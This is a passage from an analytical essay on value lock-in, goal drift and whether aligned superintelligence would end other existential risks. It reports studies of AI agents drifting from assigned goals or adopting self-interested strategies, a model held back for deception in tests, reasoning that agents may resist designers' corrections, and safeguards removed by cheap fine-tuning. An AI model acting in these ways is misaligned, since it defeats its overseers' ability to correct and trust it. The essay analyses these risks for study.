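or 1 in 100 billion. Over a million years this comes to about 1 in 100,000. A single copy would last 10,000 years on average. With seven copies, the chance of failure over a million years drops to roughly 1 in 290 million, so a little extra storage buys a great deal of safety. Much the same method works for calculations, if several machines perform each step and pass on the most common answer.

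This result depends on the copies failing independently. Suppose there is also a one in a million chance each year of an event that corrupts all of them in the same way, such as a faulty update or sabotage by an insider. That is 100,000 times the risk just calculated, and the probability of such an event over a million years would be about 63 percent, however many copies there were. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that independence is a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for larger ones, since a meteor that hits a computer destroys all the data on it. They propose spreading the copies around the world, so that only a global catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy them all. That would protect against local damage such as a meteor strike, but not against a flaw that every copy has had from the beginning.

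### Keeping the institution faithful to them

Storing values perfectly doesn't guarantee that anyone will keep acting on them. The institution first needs AI systems that share those values, which means solving the alignment problem, though Finnveden and colleagues think an easier version would be enough. The systems would only have to share the founders' values approximately, and they wouldn't need to be smarter than people or compete with unaligned AI, which an institution that dominated the world could ban. If nobody solves even this version, they expect misaligned AI to end up ruling the world, so failure would hardly leave humans in control of the future.

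The systems then have to stay aligned while they learn. Human values are spread across habits, intuitions and ways of thinking that experience can alter. The same may be true of AI, in which case its goals could not be preserved just by protecting a separate file. Goals also rely on concepts whose meaning can shift. An AI ordered to protect all persons would eventually have to decide whether a copied mind is one person or two, a question the founders may never have considered.

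The main remedy is to consult the original AI. When a hard case comes up, the institution starts several fresh copies of it, describes the case to each in a different way, with the arguments in a different order, and lets them discuss it. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court to interpret the US Constitution. For everyday work, the institution can periodically reset its systems to a tested state. For jobs that need long experience, such as research, it can assign supervisors that spend much less time on the problem and so have less opportunity to drift. If a question keeps dividing the copies, the institution can choose a safe, second-best option and avoid the subject from then on. In the extreme case, it could stop all philosophy or all technological progress.

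Restarting an old copy works only if somebody can distinguish drift in the system's values from learning. Finnveden and colleagues suggest summarising the experienced system's conclusion for a less informed version of the system, and checking whether that version is confident that the conclusion breaks a rule it never wanted broken. But the less informed version might be just as confident when the conclusion is correct. For example, a mind stored by a slave-owning society would probably report support for abolition as drift.

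The fresh copy also needs a briefing, which may come from a system that has already drifted. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that every agent tested tended to drift from its assigned goal in long tasks under pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, which had to maximise a fund's profits in a simulated stock market while receiving messages that urged them to invest in low-emission companies. Over 30 rounds the newer models hardly drifted, unlike the older GPT-4o-mini. The researchers then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, and gave them its record. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both without extended reasoning, drifted too, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the original goal. Several fresh copies that read the same misleading record could therefore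 make the same mistake, which a majority vote can't fix. GPT-5.1's results suggest that better training can reduce the problem.

Systems that keep training after release seem more vulnerable. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reported that safety declined in every model that trained on data it had generated itself, and that the damage accumulated as training went on. In the experiments of *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025), agents that learned from experience moved towards self-interested strategies, and this behaviour could spread from one agent to others. These results show that drift is a problem when nothing is done to prevent it, but they are weaker evidence about an institution that spends a large part of its wealth on resets and supervision. Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could, more likely than not, eliminate almost any internal drift it wanted to, but they concede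 they can't identify every possible source.

### Preventing disruption

A faithful institution could still fall to enemies. Finnveden and colleagues assume it starts with uncontested military and economic power, perhaps because most of the world's powers agreed to create it. They then consider what has brought down past states. A world institution would have no foreign rivals on Earth to invade it. AI systems don't age, so the institution need not face a succession crisis, though it is unclear how much this matters. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but Anders Sandberg's analysis indicates that, without ageing, the average dictator would have held power only four years longer.

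Rebellions better illustrate what AI changes. A coup usually needs soldiers or officials to join in, or at least stand aside. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also points out that a regime could ensure the permanent loyalty of AI supporters much more easily than that of human ones. A general strike would achieve nothing if machines did all the essential work.

The institution could even assign an AI to watch every person. At 2022 prices, chips with probably at least the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. That is far too much to spend on everybody now, but it might be a small share of output in a world where AI systems greatly outnumber people. Finnveden and colleagues think much less would be enough. The institution would mainly have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, from becoming a military rival and from leaving for space without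 permission. Natural disasters would rarely threaten it, because machines with nuclear power could survive the years of darkness after a large impact. (Alien civilisations and the eventual exhaustion of usable resources would still set limits.)

Their main uncertainty about threats from enemies is cybersecurity, since a single hack might do damage worldwide if power were centralised enough. An institution that runs on copies of one system has weak points that a divided world lacks.

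### Ways to last without a grand design

MacAskill describes several other developments that could make values last. One is immortality. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with himself. Another is the ability to design one's successors. Rulers who choose the preferences of the next generation, most of whom will probably be AI, don't need to spy on it, because it will sincerely support them. The same ability could keep a society's morals from changing even without a dictator, if each generation made sure the next one agreed with it. People may also learn to edit their own minds, and a zealot could then choose to become incapable of doubt.

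Other developments would remove the usual causes of upheaval. At technological maturity, no new inventions would remain to upset the balance of power. And if defending territory became much easier than attacking it, even weak groups could keep what they had indefinitely. Defenders' past advantages, such as castles and trenches, have always been temporary, but MacAskill thinks distance might make whole star systems easy to defend. Whoever claimed them first, or bought them at auction, could then own them for good, even if no single power ruled the world.

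Editing one's mind to rule out doubt comes much closer to real lock-in than immortality alone, which keeps a person in power but doesn't stop them from changing what they want.

A regime could pass the point of no return well before anyone had the technology to hold power permanently. MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who can make it very likely that they stay in power for ten years. They use those ten years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

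If the first term lasts ten years and each later term is twice as long as the one before, 17 terms would cover more than 1.3 million years. But the leaders have to succeed every time. If each extension had a 95 percent chance of working, the chance of getting through all 17 would be about 42 percent, and at 99 percent it would be about 84 percent. So the argument depends on the leaders becoming more secure with each term, or at least starting out extremely secure. This is plausible if their technology keeps improving and nobody else's does, but much less plausible if their rivals have similar AI.

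### How much might this century settle?

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread around their average. A fall of about a third would reduce the standard deviation, which is the typical distance from that average, by only about 18 percent.

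This is an average over different ways the century could go. It might mean a one in three chance that everything gets settled and a two in three chance that nothing does, or a moderate narrowing in almost every case. Either way, if MacAskill is right, most of the uncertainty about how well the future goes will probably outlast the century.

That counts against the idea that superintelligence would settle the outcome, though his figure also covers cases where it doesn't arrive this century. MacAskill cites a Metaculus forecast that gives AGI, on one definition, a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2100. Even if the whole reduction came from cases where it does, the average reduction in those cases would be only about 37 percent. MacAskill doesn't derive his estimate from a model, so it deserves limited weight. But he leaves most of the future open even though he is arguing that lock-in is important.

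### Does lock-in require a sudden takeover?

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson (2022) replied to an earlier version of MacAskill's argument. He says that immortality produces neither stable values nor a takeover. He points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations can in principle live for ever, yet their values often change greatly, and that software is also immortal but rots. He doubts that an AI would keep its values in a separate module unaffected by learning. The only scenario he finds remotely capable of producing a permanent ruler is one in which a single AI quickly becomes more capable than all of humanity, and he has long been sceptical of that.

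He is right about immortality, but Finnveden and colleagues don't rely on it alone. The institutions they describe could also restart their founders to ask what they meant, which a city council can't do. Software usually deteriorates because the systems around it change while its code stays the same. An institution that controlled its surroundings could slow this, although it might have to accept stagnation.

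Hanson's doubt about takeovers is harder to answer. Finnveden and colleagues avoid it by imagining that the great powers agree to set up the institution. This needs no sudden leap in AI, but it does need more agreement than the great powers have ever reached. MacAskill expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than the rest, because even a small lead could grow quickly during an intelligence explosion. That is fairly close to the scenario Hanson rejects. So if AI progress stays gradual and widely shared, a permanent world regime becomes much less likely, though still possible. Hanson's objection would not apply to lock-in through easy defence, which works without a ruler.

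### Would the machines rewrite their own goals?

Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, argues that no designed superintelligence would keep its goals. Such a system pursues a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome, and is by definition clever enough to defeat any protection humans put around that rule. It will eventually discover that changing the rule is easier than doing the work needed for a high score.

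Menezes's example is a puzzle with eight numbered tiles on a three-by-three grid. After *n* moves, the AI's score is 100 − *n* if the tiles are in order and −*n* if they are not, so a solution in two moves earns 98. But an AI that can rewrite the rule could give itself an infinite score for any arrangement, after which it would have no reason to move another tile. Menezes concludes that designed superintelligences become inert, while ones that arise through evolution seek to persist and are dangerous. He thinks strong protection for the utility function would make things worse, because the AI would have more time to start an evolutionary process before it went idle.

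If he were right, a misaligned superintelligence might eventually stop and give its surviving subjects another chance. An aligned one would stop protecting them.

The argument depends on which rule the AI uses to judge the change. Rewriting earns an infinite score under the new rule, but under the current rule it leaves the tiles out of order and earns less than zero, so an AI using its current rule would rather solve the puzzle. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved more generally that an agent that foresees the effects of changing itself, and judges them by its current goals, will make only harmless changes even if it is free to make any change at any time. Bill Hibbard had reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011).

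The same work partly supports Menezes. Everitt and colleagues also proved that an agent which judges the future by whatever goals it will have at that time does best to change its goals so that every outcome gets the top score. They warn that systems built to maximise reward at each step may be of this kind. Such an agent might still not become inert. In the worst case, its only goal would be to survive and keep its perfect score, which would make it hard to stop. It is also unclear whether trained AI systems have a single explicit utility function, as the theorems assume.

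Menezes has described one way an AI could fail, but he hasn't shown that every designed AI will fail this way. An institution running many systems could also notice that one had gone idle and replace it. However, the theorem that counters his argument also implies that such an agent would resist its designers' changes, which would make it hard to correct.

### Would selection undo alignment?

*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* summarises an argument called Substrate Needs Convergence. In this argument, a superintelligence would consist of many parts that repair, upgrade and copy themselves. It couldn't foresee every effect of these changes, so some parts would come to favour growth more than it intended. Those parts would spread at the expense of the others. The argument depends on its fifth step, the claim that no system could ever have enough control to stop this. In the long run the machines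 would expand until the Earth was uninhabitable for biological life, whatever values they started with.

The author aims only to show that the argument is plausible, and does not prove the fifth step. In the comments under the post, one critic replied that small errors need not build up. The critic noted that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates by adding backups and staying well within safe limits, and argued that a superintelligence should be better at this. A defender answered that control fails wherever nobody thought to look, and cited the Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight even though the company and its regulator had procedures that should have prevented it and two earlier disasters to learn from.

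Another participant put the dispute into a formula, in a further exchange. If *x* is the AI's capability, its effect on the world is

*y* = *x*^*a* − *x*^*b*,

where *a* is the rate at which its control grows and *b* the rate at which the things it has to control multiply. Once *x* is above 1, the effect is good if *a* is larger than *b* and bad if it is smaller. This describes the disagreement well but doesn't resolve it, because nobody knows either number.

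Selection can act only on variations that copies inherit. Finnveden and colleagues point out that error correction can almost eliminate random copying mistakes, and frequent resets would erase most of what a part had learned before it could pass it on. The argument from selection is therefore weak when applied to a stagnant institution that resets its machines often. It is stronger when applied to a civilisation that keeps learning, inventing and spreading through space, which most people would want an aligned superintelligence to make possible. Even then, one commenter suggested, an aligned system that foresaw it would eventually go wrong could help people for 20 years and then destroy itself. People would then have to deal with later dangers on their own.

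If Substrate Needs Convergence is correct, very different starting points all lead to the extinction of biological life. Extinction is itself a lock-in, so the argument doesn't show that the future stays open.

### The same tools for security and tyranny

Some things may be worth making permanent, such as basic human rights or a ban on weapons that could end civilisation. Finnveden and colleagues add that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from ever becoming locked in. A free society that can't prevent a permanent dictatorship is at risk of becoming one for as long as it lasts.

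They would prefer an institution that resists all change except through a few processes that people endorse, such as voting and moral reflection. But this institution would need much of what a tyranny needs: loyal machines, protected copies of its founding rules, and enough surveillance to stop anyone from building a rival. Hanson thinks MacAskill underestimates this danger. MacAskill would like humanity to spend a long time reflecting before it does anything irreversible, but a power strong enough to enforce the wait could also make itself permanent.

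Permanent commitments can be dangerous even when they are meant to keep the peace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that advanced AI could let a country bind itself irrevocably to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction. This might deter attackers for centuries, but nobody could call off the retaliation if a false alarm triggered it.

In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin (2026), MacAskill argued against aiming for any particular utopia, since locking in today's best guesses could also lock in errors that nobody can see yet. An amendable charter lowers this risk, but it also gives a future tyrant a legal way to abolish its protections.

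The two-case argument depends on an aligned superintelligence removing the other dangers permanently, so anyone who accepts that premise is relying on at least some lock-in. They also have to trust whoever decides which parts of the arrangement later generations may change.

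## How an aligned superintelligence could reduce other dangers, and which it could add

The two-case argument holds only if an aligned superintelligence would remove every other threat to human survival without creating one that it can't remove. Optimists about AI seldom argue for the first half of this in public. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) collects what guests said about the risks of AI in the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews with scientists, entrepreneurs and others. Two language models separately broke each guest's remarks into conclusions and premises, including unspoken premises. A third model compared both versions with the source and settled on one. Two people then checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning, and neither had any reservation about 196 of them.

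Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Only six chains of reasoning, from five speakers, held that superintelligence would solve humanity's existential threats. Twice as many speakers argued that nobody has a credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and the counts measure how common an argument is, not how good it is. About two-thirds of the basic disagreements between optimists and pessimists concerned causes and forecasts, and only about a tenth concerned values, so evidence could in principle settle much of the dispute.

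As Koçak and colleagues reconstruct it, the argument is that a superintelligence could identify and neutralise threats such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change, so AI is more likely to save humanity from destroying itself than to destroy it. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises address only the probability that AI saves humanity, not the probability that it destroys humanity. The argument also treats very different dangers alike. A superintelligence could deflect an asteroid alone, but it would need others' cooperation to disarm a nuclear power.

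### Shulman's list

Carl Shulman, one of the three researchers behind *AGI and Lock-in*, has given more specific reasons for optimism. He thinks it quite likely that, if civilisation survives, the rate of existential catastrophe will approach zero within a few centuries, because:

1. wealth and technology will protect people from all natural disasters;
2. cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation everywhere will protect them from biological threats;
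3. countries that stay out of a nuclear war will be able to survive the nuclear winter;
4. cheap local production will keep supply chains short, so that industry can regrow after a disruption;
5. settlements in space will survive disasters that strike only one place;
6. aligned AI will block threats from misaligned AI, among other things;
7. advanced technology will make stable policies possible, such as AI police who enforce a treaty against war with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years, and the world will probably end up in some stable situation.

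Much of this would follow from wealth and technology whatever their source, and a superintelligence would mainly bring it sooner. Food for a nuclear winter, short supply chains and settlements in space would let enough people survive a disaster to rebuild. That is enough to avoid extinction, but it wouldn't prevent the disaster or save the people who died in it. The AI police differ from these measures because they would need authority over people.

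### What knowledge could do on its own

Stopping an asteroid is mainly an engineering problem: finding it decades ahead and changing its speed slightly. If one ignores the curve of its orbit, a change of one centimetre per second moves an asteroid about 6,300 kilometres off course in twenty years, which is close to the radius of the Earth. NASA tested deflection on a small scale in 2022, when its DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, a moon about 160 metres across, and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour. An asteroid five kilometres across would contain roughly 30,000 times as much material, so deflecting it would take far more force or far more warning. But one country could do this alone. Koch's doubt that a superintelligence could eliminate this risk therefore seems too strong, although the same technology could also be used to push an asteroid towards the Earth.

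Koch could have made a better case with volcanoes. Nobody knows how to stop a supereruption, which could throw up enough ash and sulphur to dim the sun and ruin harvests for years. Perhaps a superintelligence would find a way, but people could also survive on stored food, or food that grows without sunlight, until the sky cleared. The same supplies would help after a large asteroid impact or a nuclear war, either of which could also darken the sky.

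Knowledge can also do a great deal against pandemics, even engineered ones. Let *R* be the number of people whom each infected person infects when nobody is immune, and *f* the fraction of those infections that protective measures prevent. An outbreak shrinks if

*R* × (1 − *f*) < 1.

For a virus with an *R* of 3, the measures have to prevent more than two-thirds of infections. For one that spreads like measles, with an *R* of about 15, they have to prevent more than 93 percent. No single measure is likely to prevent that many, but several together could. If filtered air, germ-killing light and early detection each prevented 60 percent of infections independently, only 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 percent, would still occur, which is just few enough to stop the virus from spreading.

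These barriers work even if nobody knows who made the virus or what it is. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) adds that AI could spot a threatening virus early enough to contain it, and could make contact tracing more effective by giving each person advice based on detailed information about their exposure. The remaining difficulty is mostly physical, because even a perfectly designed air filter would have to be installed in hundreds of millions of buildings.

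### What would need authority

Forethought also proposes screening systems to stop malicious people from synthesising dangerous viruses. An air filter protects the people in a building whatever their neighbours do, but screening fails if an attacker can get synthetic DNA from even one supplier that doesn't screen orders. If 99 percent of a thousand suppliers comply, ten still don't. Somebody must therefore be able to make every supplier in every country comply.

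Preventing nuclear war depends even more on other people's decisions. Better warning systems would help. In September 1983 a Soviet system reported incoming American missiles, and war may have been avoided only because the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. But reducing arsenals requires rivals to agree. Forethought points out that governments sometimes reject a treaty they would all like because they can't be sure the others will keep it. Human inspectors could check, but they might also learn military secrets. An AI inspector could examine a site and report only whether its owner was complying. AI negotiators could also compare a huge number of possible deals, using confidential information that neither side would show the other.

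All of this helps governments that want an agreement, but it does nothing about a government that believes it needs its weapons to stay in power. A superintelligence could try to make those weapons useless by building a perfect missile defence for one side, but a rival that learned of the defence might attack before it was finished. A superintelligence could also enforce disarmament, and Forethought suggests letting sufficiently reliable AI systems enforce certain parts of a treaty, but states would then have given a machine power over their armed forces. Without such enforcement, a superintelligence might still eliminate the risk that nuclear war causes extinction by making sure that neutral countries can feed themselves, but a war that kills hundreds of millions would remain possible.

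Climate change is partly a technical problem, which a superintelligence could help solve, and partly a political one. If a superintelligence made clean energy cheaper than coal, oil and gas everywhere, most countries would switch without a treaty. Someone would still have to pay to remove the carbon already in the air. Reflecting sunlight back into space might be cheap enough for one country to do alone, even though other countries may want a different temperature. If the reflection stopped suddenly, the warming would return quickly. A superintelligence could calculate the effects of reflecting different amounts of sunlight, but countries would still have to settle who is entitled to choose the amount.

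To defend against weapons that nobody has invented yet, a superintelligence would have to work out what people could build before they built it. Forethought recommends speeding up protective technologies so that they arrive before the dangers they protect against. When AI is progressing quickly, speeding up a defence by a few months might be enough for it to arrive first. One company or country can often do this alone, whereas delaying a dangerous technology more often needs a consensus. If the weapon comes first anyway, AI could check that nobody is building it, perhaps with less loss of privacy than surveillance usually brings. Forethought also warns that such tools could help a small clique gain power and keep it, or help people extort concessions by making threats they can't take back. How much monitoring humanity would need depends on how easy it is to make the worst weapons.

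### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones bring both benefits and harms, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many white and grey balls but no black one. Bostrom thinks this is largely luck. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large factories, but nobody knew that before physicists had worked out how to build them. People also can't put a ball back, because they have no good way to uninvent a technology.

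Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world also has no reliable way to solve global problems that require cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that at least a few would welcome destruction. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. That is far less severe than an existential catastrophe, so the hypothesis could be true even if no invention ever threatened human survival.

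He describes four types of vulnerability. "Easy nukes" are weapons so destructive and so simple that a handful of malicious people could devastate the world. In a "safe first strike", powerful states can cause such devastation and have an incentive to do it. In "worse global warming", a great many people each have a reason to do a little damage, which adds up. "Surprising strangelets" are inventions whose danger nobody foresees, named after a hypothetical form of matter that some feared a particle accelerator might create.

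A superintelligence would be most obviously useful against unforeseen dangers from experiments, because it could work out the physics before anyone ran them. Verified agreements might prevent a first strike, and cheap, harmless substitutes might keep small harms from accumulating. The hardest danger to prevent is a weapon that is easy to make. Unless there is a defence against it, somebody has to watch everyone who could make it, so Bostrom discusses very intrusive policing and much stronger global governance as possible remedies.

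### Recipes for ruin

The scientist Michael Nielsen, of the Astera Institute, took up Bostrom's hypothesis in a 2025 talk about why experts disagree over superintelligence. He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and use and could kill more than 90 percent of humanity, or all of it. Nobody knows of one, but one candidate is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Scientists who had been working towards mirror life recently stopped and published a warning. Another candidate is a simple nuclear bomb, at least as a trigger for a wider war. Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, told the writer John McPhee that he knew of a design so simple that he didn't want to describe it, though the nuclear material would still be hard to get.

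Nielsen argues that understanding nature deeply always brings power both to help and to harm. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, and it also led to nuclear weapons. At present, using such knowledge for mass murder takes skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits, some of them trained scientists, and police found that it had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, according to the historian Charles Townshend. But its attacks killed only dozens. A superintelligence could give a similar group the skill that Aum lacked.

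Nielsen doesn't expect aligned systems to provide lasting protection by refusing dangerous requests. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that he could retrain an openly available model for a few hundred dollars to give far more help with pandemic agents. Armies are unlikely to accept systems that hold back dangerous truths, and many developers of open models won't want them either. An unrestricted system is also easier to build than a restricted one, because "understand reality as deeply as possible" is a clear goal, whereas people will always argue about which knowledge is too dangerous to share.

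Nielsen thinks superintelligence is dangerous because it gives so much power, whether to people or to machines. He had already argued in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) that a perfectly obedient system could do enormous damage if it obeyed Vladimir Putin or Aum Shinrikyo. He thinks people who find a machine takeover implausible often make the mistake of dismissing existential risk altogether, when a takeover is only one of the things that could go wrong.

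He argues that alignment research aimed at preventing a takeover reduces some risks but also brings dangerous capabilities closer, because it makes superintelligence easier to sell. Companies will pay for this research anyway, because customers want systems that do as they ask. Far fewer people will fund safety work that can't be sold, such as keeping dangerous technologies from spreading.

Some evidence suggests that better alignment methods speed up AI development. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was deceptive in tests, so a company with better methods might have released such a model sooner. But if companies and governments would build superintelligence almost as quickly without good alignment methods, giving up the research would gain a little time and greatly increase the chance of losing control. One commenter on Nielsen's talk replied roughly this way, describing alignment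 research as the only organised attempt to get a good outcome from a race without brakes. Nielsen's argument is more persuasive as a case for also funding other kinds of safety.

Nielsen's obedient system is aligned only with its users, so it does not refute the claim that a superintelligence aligned with everyone would remove the other dangers. But alignment with everyone is a demanding condition, because a developer could make a system do what its users intend, which is what most customers would pay for, and still fail to make it safe for everyone else.

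### Refusing and defending

A system aligned with everyone could decline to invent certain things. Another commenter on Nielsen's talk suggested giving it the principle of never developing technologies that human institutions can't keep up with. This may be workable, because people have often foreseen such dangers early. Physicists thought of a nuclear chain reaction before anyone had discovered fission, and biologists are already warning about mirror life, which doesn't exist yet. A superintelligence should be better at this kind of foresight.

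But one system's restraint doesn't bind the others. If a rival laboratory releases a slightly weaker system with no such principle, people who want a recipe for ruin will use that one. The careful system would then have to stop the careless one or defend against whatever it invents. (What happens when several superintelligences disagree is a larger subject.)

Nielsen stresses that whether people can defend against a recipe for ruin depends partly on whether the defence comes first. A virus that would devastate one population may do nothing to another that is already immune, and intercontinental missiles would have mattered much less if someone had already built an effective shield. He also considers "dominant" recipes, which are extremely difficult to defend against regardless of the order of discovery. A cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface would be one, although he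 finds this implausible. He takes easily made self-replicating machines more seriously. The only protection against a dominant recipe would be to keep people from discovering or using it.

Even when defences are possible, they have to be ready in time on nearly every occasion. Suppose that 100 dangerous inventions lie ahead, and that each independently has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe before the defence is ready. The chance of getting past all of them is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. If the risk from each is 0.1 percent, the chance of getting past them all rises to about 90 percent.

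Making the same inventions faster doesn't change these figures by itself. Speed does harm if it leaves less time to prepare for each invention or leads to inventions that people would otherwise never have made, and Nielsen thinks superintelligence could do both. An aligned superintelligence would also speed up the design of defences, but it would have more trouble speeding up their installation. Defenders need factories to make vaccines and workers to fit filters, while an attacker may need only a small laboratory. Robots would narrow this gap. Superintelligence may therefore benefit whichever side was held back more by a lack of ideas, which was a large part of the problem for a group like Aum.

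One of the commenters nevertheless thought a fully aligned superintelligence worth having, because it could provide a stable solution, while the defences people can build without one only delay the dangers. The same person expected that it would have to dissolve existing governments, which would resist. Someone else proposed a narrower task, in which the system keeps existing institutions and steps in only to prevent existential or nearly existential dangers. This seems the most attractive version, but it needs more authority than it appears to, because the system couldn't stop someone from making a weapon in a garage without some way of knowing what happens there.

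Nielsen thinks that recipes for ruin will probably be found one day if discovery continues under present institutions, though he admits he can't prove it. Any route to extinction that people can now describe in detail doesn't take superhuman intelligence to discover. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether humanity could survive technology. But Nielsen agrees with him that people have dealt surprisingly well with the problems technology creates, and writes that he would probably leave the matter to future generations if superintelligence weren't on the horizon. His worry is therefore largely about speed, and an aligned superintelligence might be able to control its own speed.

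### The weaknesses in cryptography

AI companies faced a milder form of this problem in 2026, when their models found flaws in the mathematics that keeps messages and bank accounts private. Defenders can use knowledge of these flaws to decide what to replace, but attackers can also use it to find targets.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that researchers using the model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers, and a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither of these first results affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at code-breaking, because the world was already replacing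 its old cryptographic methods and testing new ones. He worried only that AI might break all the candidates. A month after the July report, more than a hundred companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks in general, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses that had always existed in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the companies, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the new American standards for encryption that quantum computers can't break. Anthropic's theoretical attacks on two of the new algorithms, published that week, are a separate matter. *OpenAI,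 Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reports that neither the companies nor the government has revealed which standards are affected, or whether the flaws break them or only weaken the assumptions behind them.

The companies told the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, and adding safeguards so that their models won't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

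This looks like a success for defence because the first people known to have found the flaws wanted to repair them, and a replacement was ready. Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) argues that testing cryptography hard makes it stronger. The joint statement cites her view that slowing legitimate research won't keep adversaries from making similar discoveries.

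Nielsen could cite the same facts. No one had publicly reported the flaws until AI made them easier to find. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third with similar models could do so too, and not everyone will report what they find. Intelligence officials also fear that China might steal the companies' work, according to VandeHei (2026) in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, which reports that the companies have not cracked the encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

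Even this case involved a dispute over authority. According to VandeHei, the Trump administration asked the companies to pause their research on breaking encryption, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, notes that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for American code-breaking, disputes such reports. Warning the public was also awkward, because officials had to say enough to make people upgrade without helping attackers or starting a panic. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe a week of apparently conflicting announcements in which cryptocurrencies plunged and even security experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was.

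Finding the flaw first doesn't protect anyone until the repair is in place, and for some secrets it is already too late. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in order to read it later, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. Let *x* be the number of years for which a message must stay secret, *y* the number of years until its sender switches to safe encryption, and *z* the number of years until an attacker can break the old kind. Some messages will be exposed too early if

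*x* + *y* > *z*.

If medical records must stay private for ten years and attackers will be able to decrypt them in five, even switching to stronger encryption today won't protect the records that attackers have already copied.

Encryption is still an easier case than biology, because a software update can reach millions of computers in a day and nobody can update the human immune system that way. Yet replacing the flawed encryption will take years. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027. Matishak and Martin report that an executive order from June 2026 requires American organisations to protect the keys of their most important systems by 2030 and gives federal agencies until 2035 to complete the change. Anyone who rediscovers the flaws before then could use them against systems that still rely on the old encryption.

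## How low existential risk would have to fall

People can deal with one danger after another, as they are now dealing with the flaws in encryption, and still be almost certain to meet one that destroys them. If superintelligence goes well, the danger from everything that comes later has to be tiny and stay tiny for superintelligence to be the last existential challenge, and we can calculate how tiny.

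If the chance of an existential catastrophe is *r* in every century, the chance of getting through *n* centuries without one is

(1 − *r*)^*n*.

(In the two-case argument, *r* stood for the chance that an aligned superintelligence removes the other dangers for good. From here on it is the risk per century.)

A million years is 10,000 centuries. If existential risk is 1 percent per century, humanity's chance of surviving that long is less than 1 in 10^43. The chance rises to about 1 in 22,000 if the risk is 0.1 percent, 37 percent if it is 0.01 percent, and about 99 percent if it is one in a million. Ord puts the risk for this century at one in six, so it would have to fall by a factor of more than 160,000 to reach one in a million.

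Ord calls a lasting state of very low risk "existential security". How low the risk must be depends on how long one wants humanity to survive and how sure one wants to be. A 99 percent chance of lasting a billion years requires a risk of about one in a billion per century, whereas an even chance of lasting a million years requires a risk of about 1 in 14,000 per century. To justify Bostrom's "probably", the risk would have to meet roughly the easier standard. The optimist who gave alignment a 90 percent chance had to believe that an aligned superintelligence was slightly more likely than not to remove the other dangers for good, which would mean for at least a million years on a modest reading.

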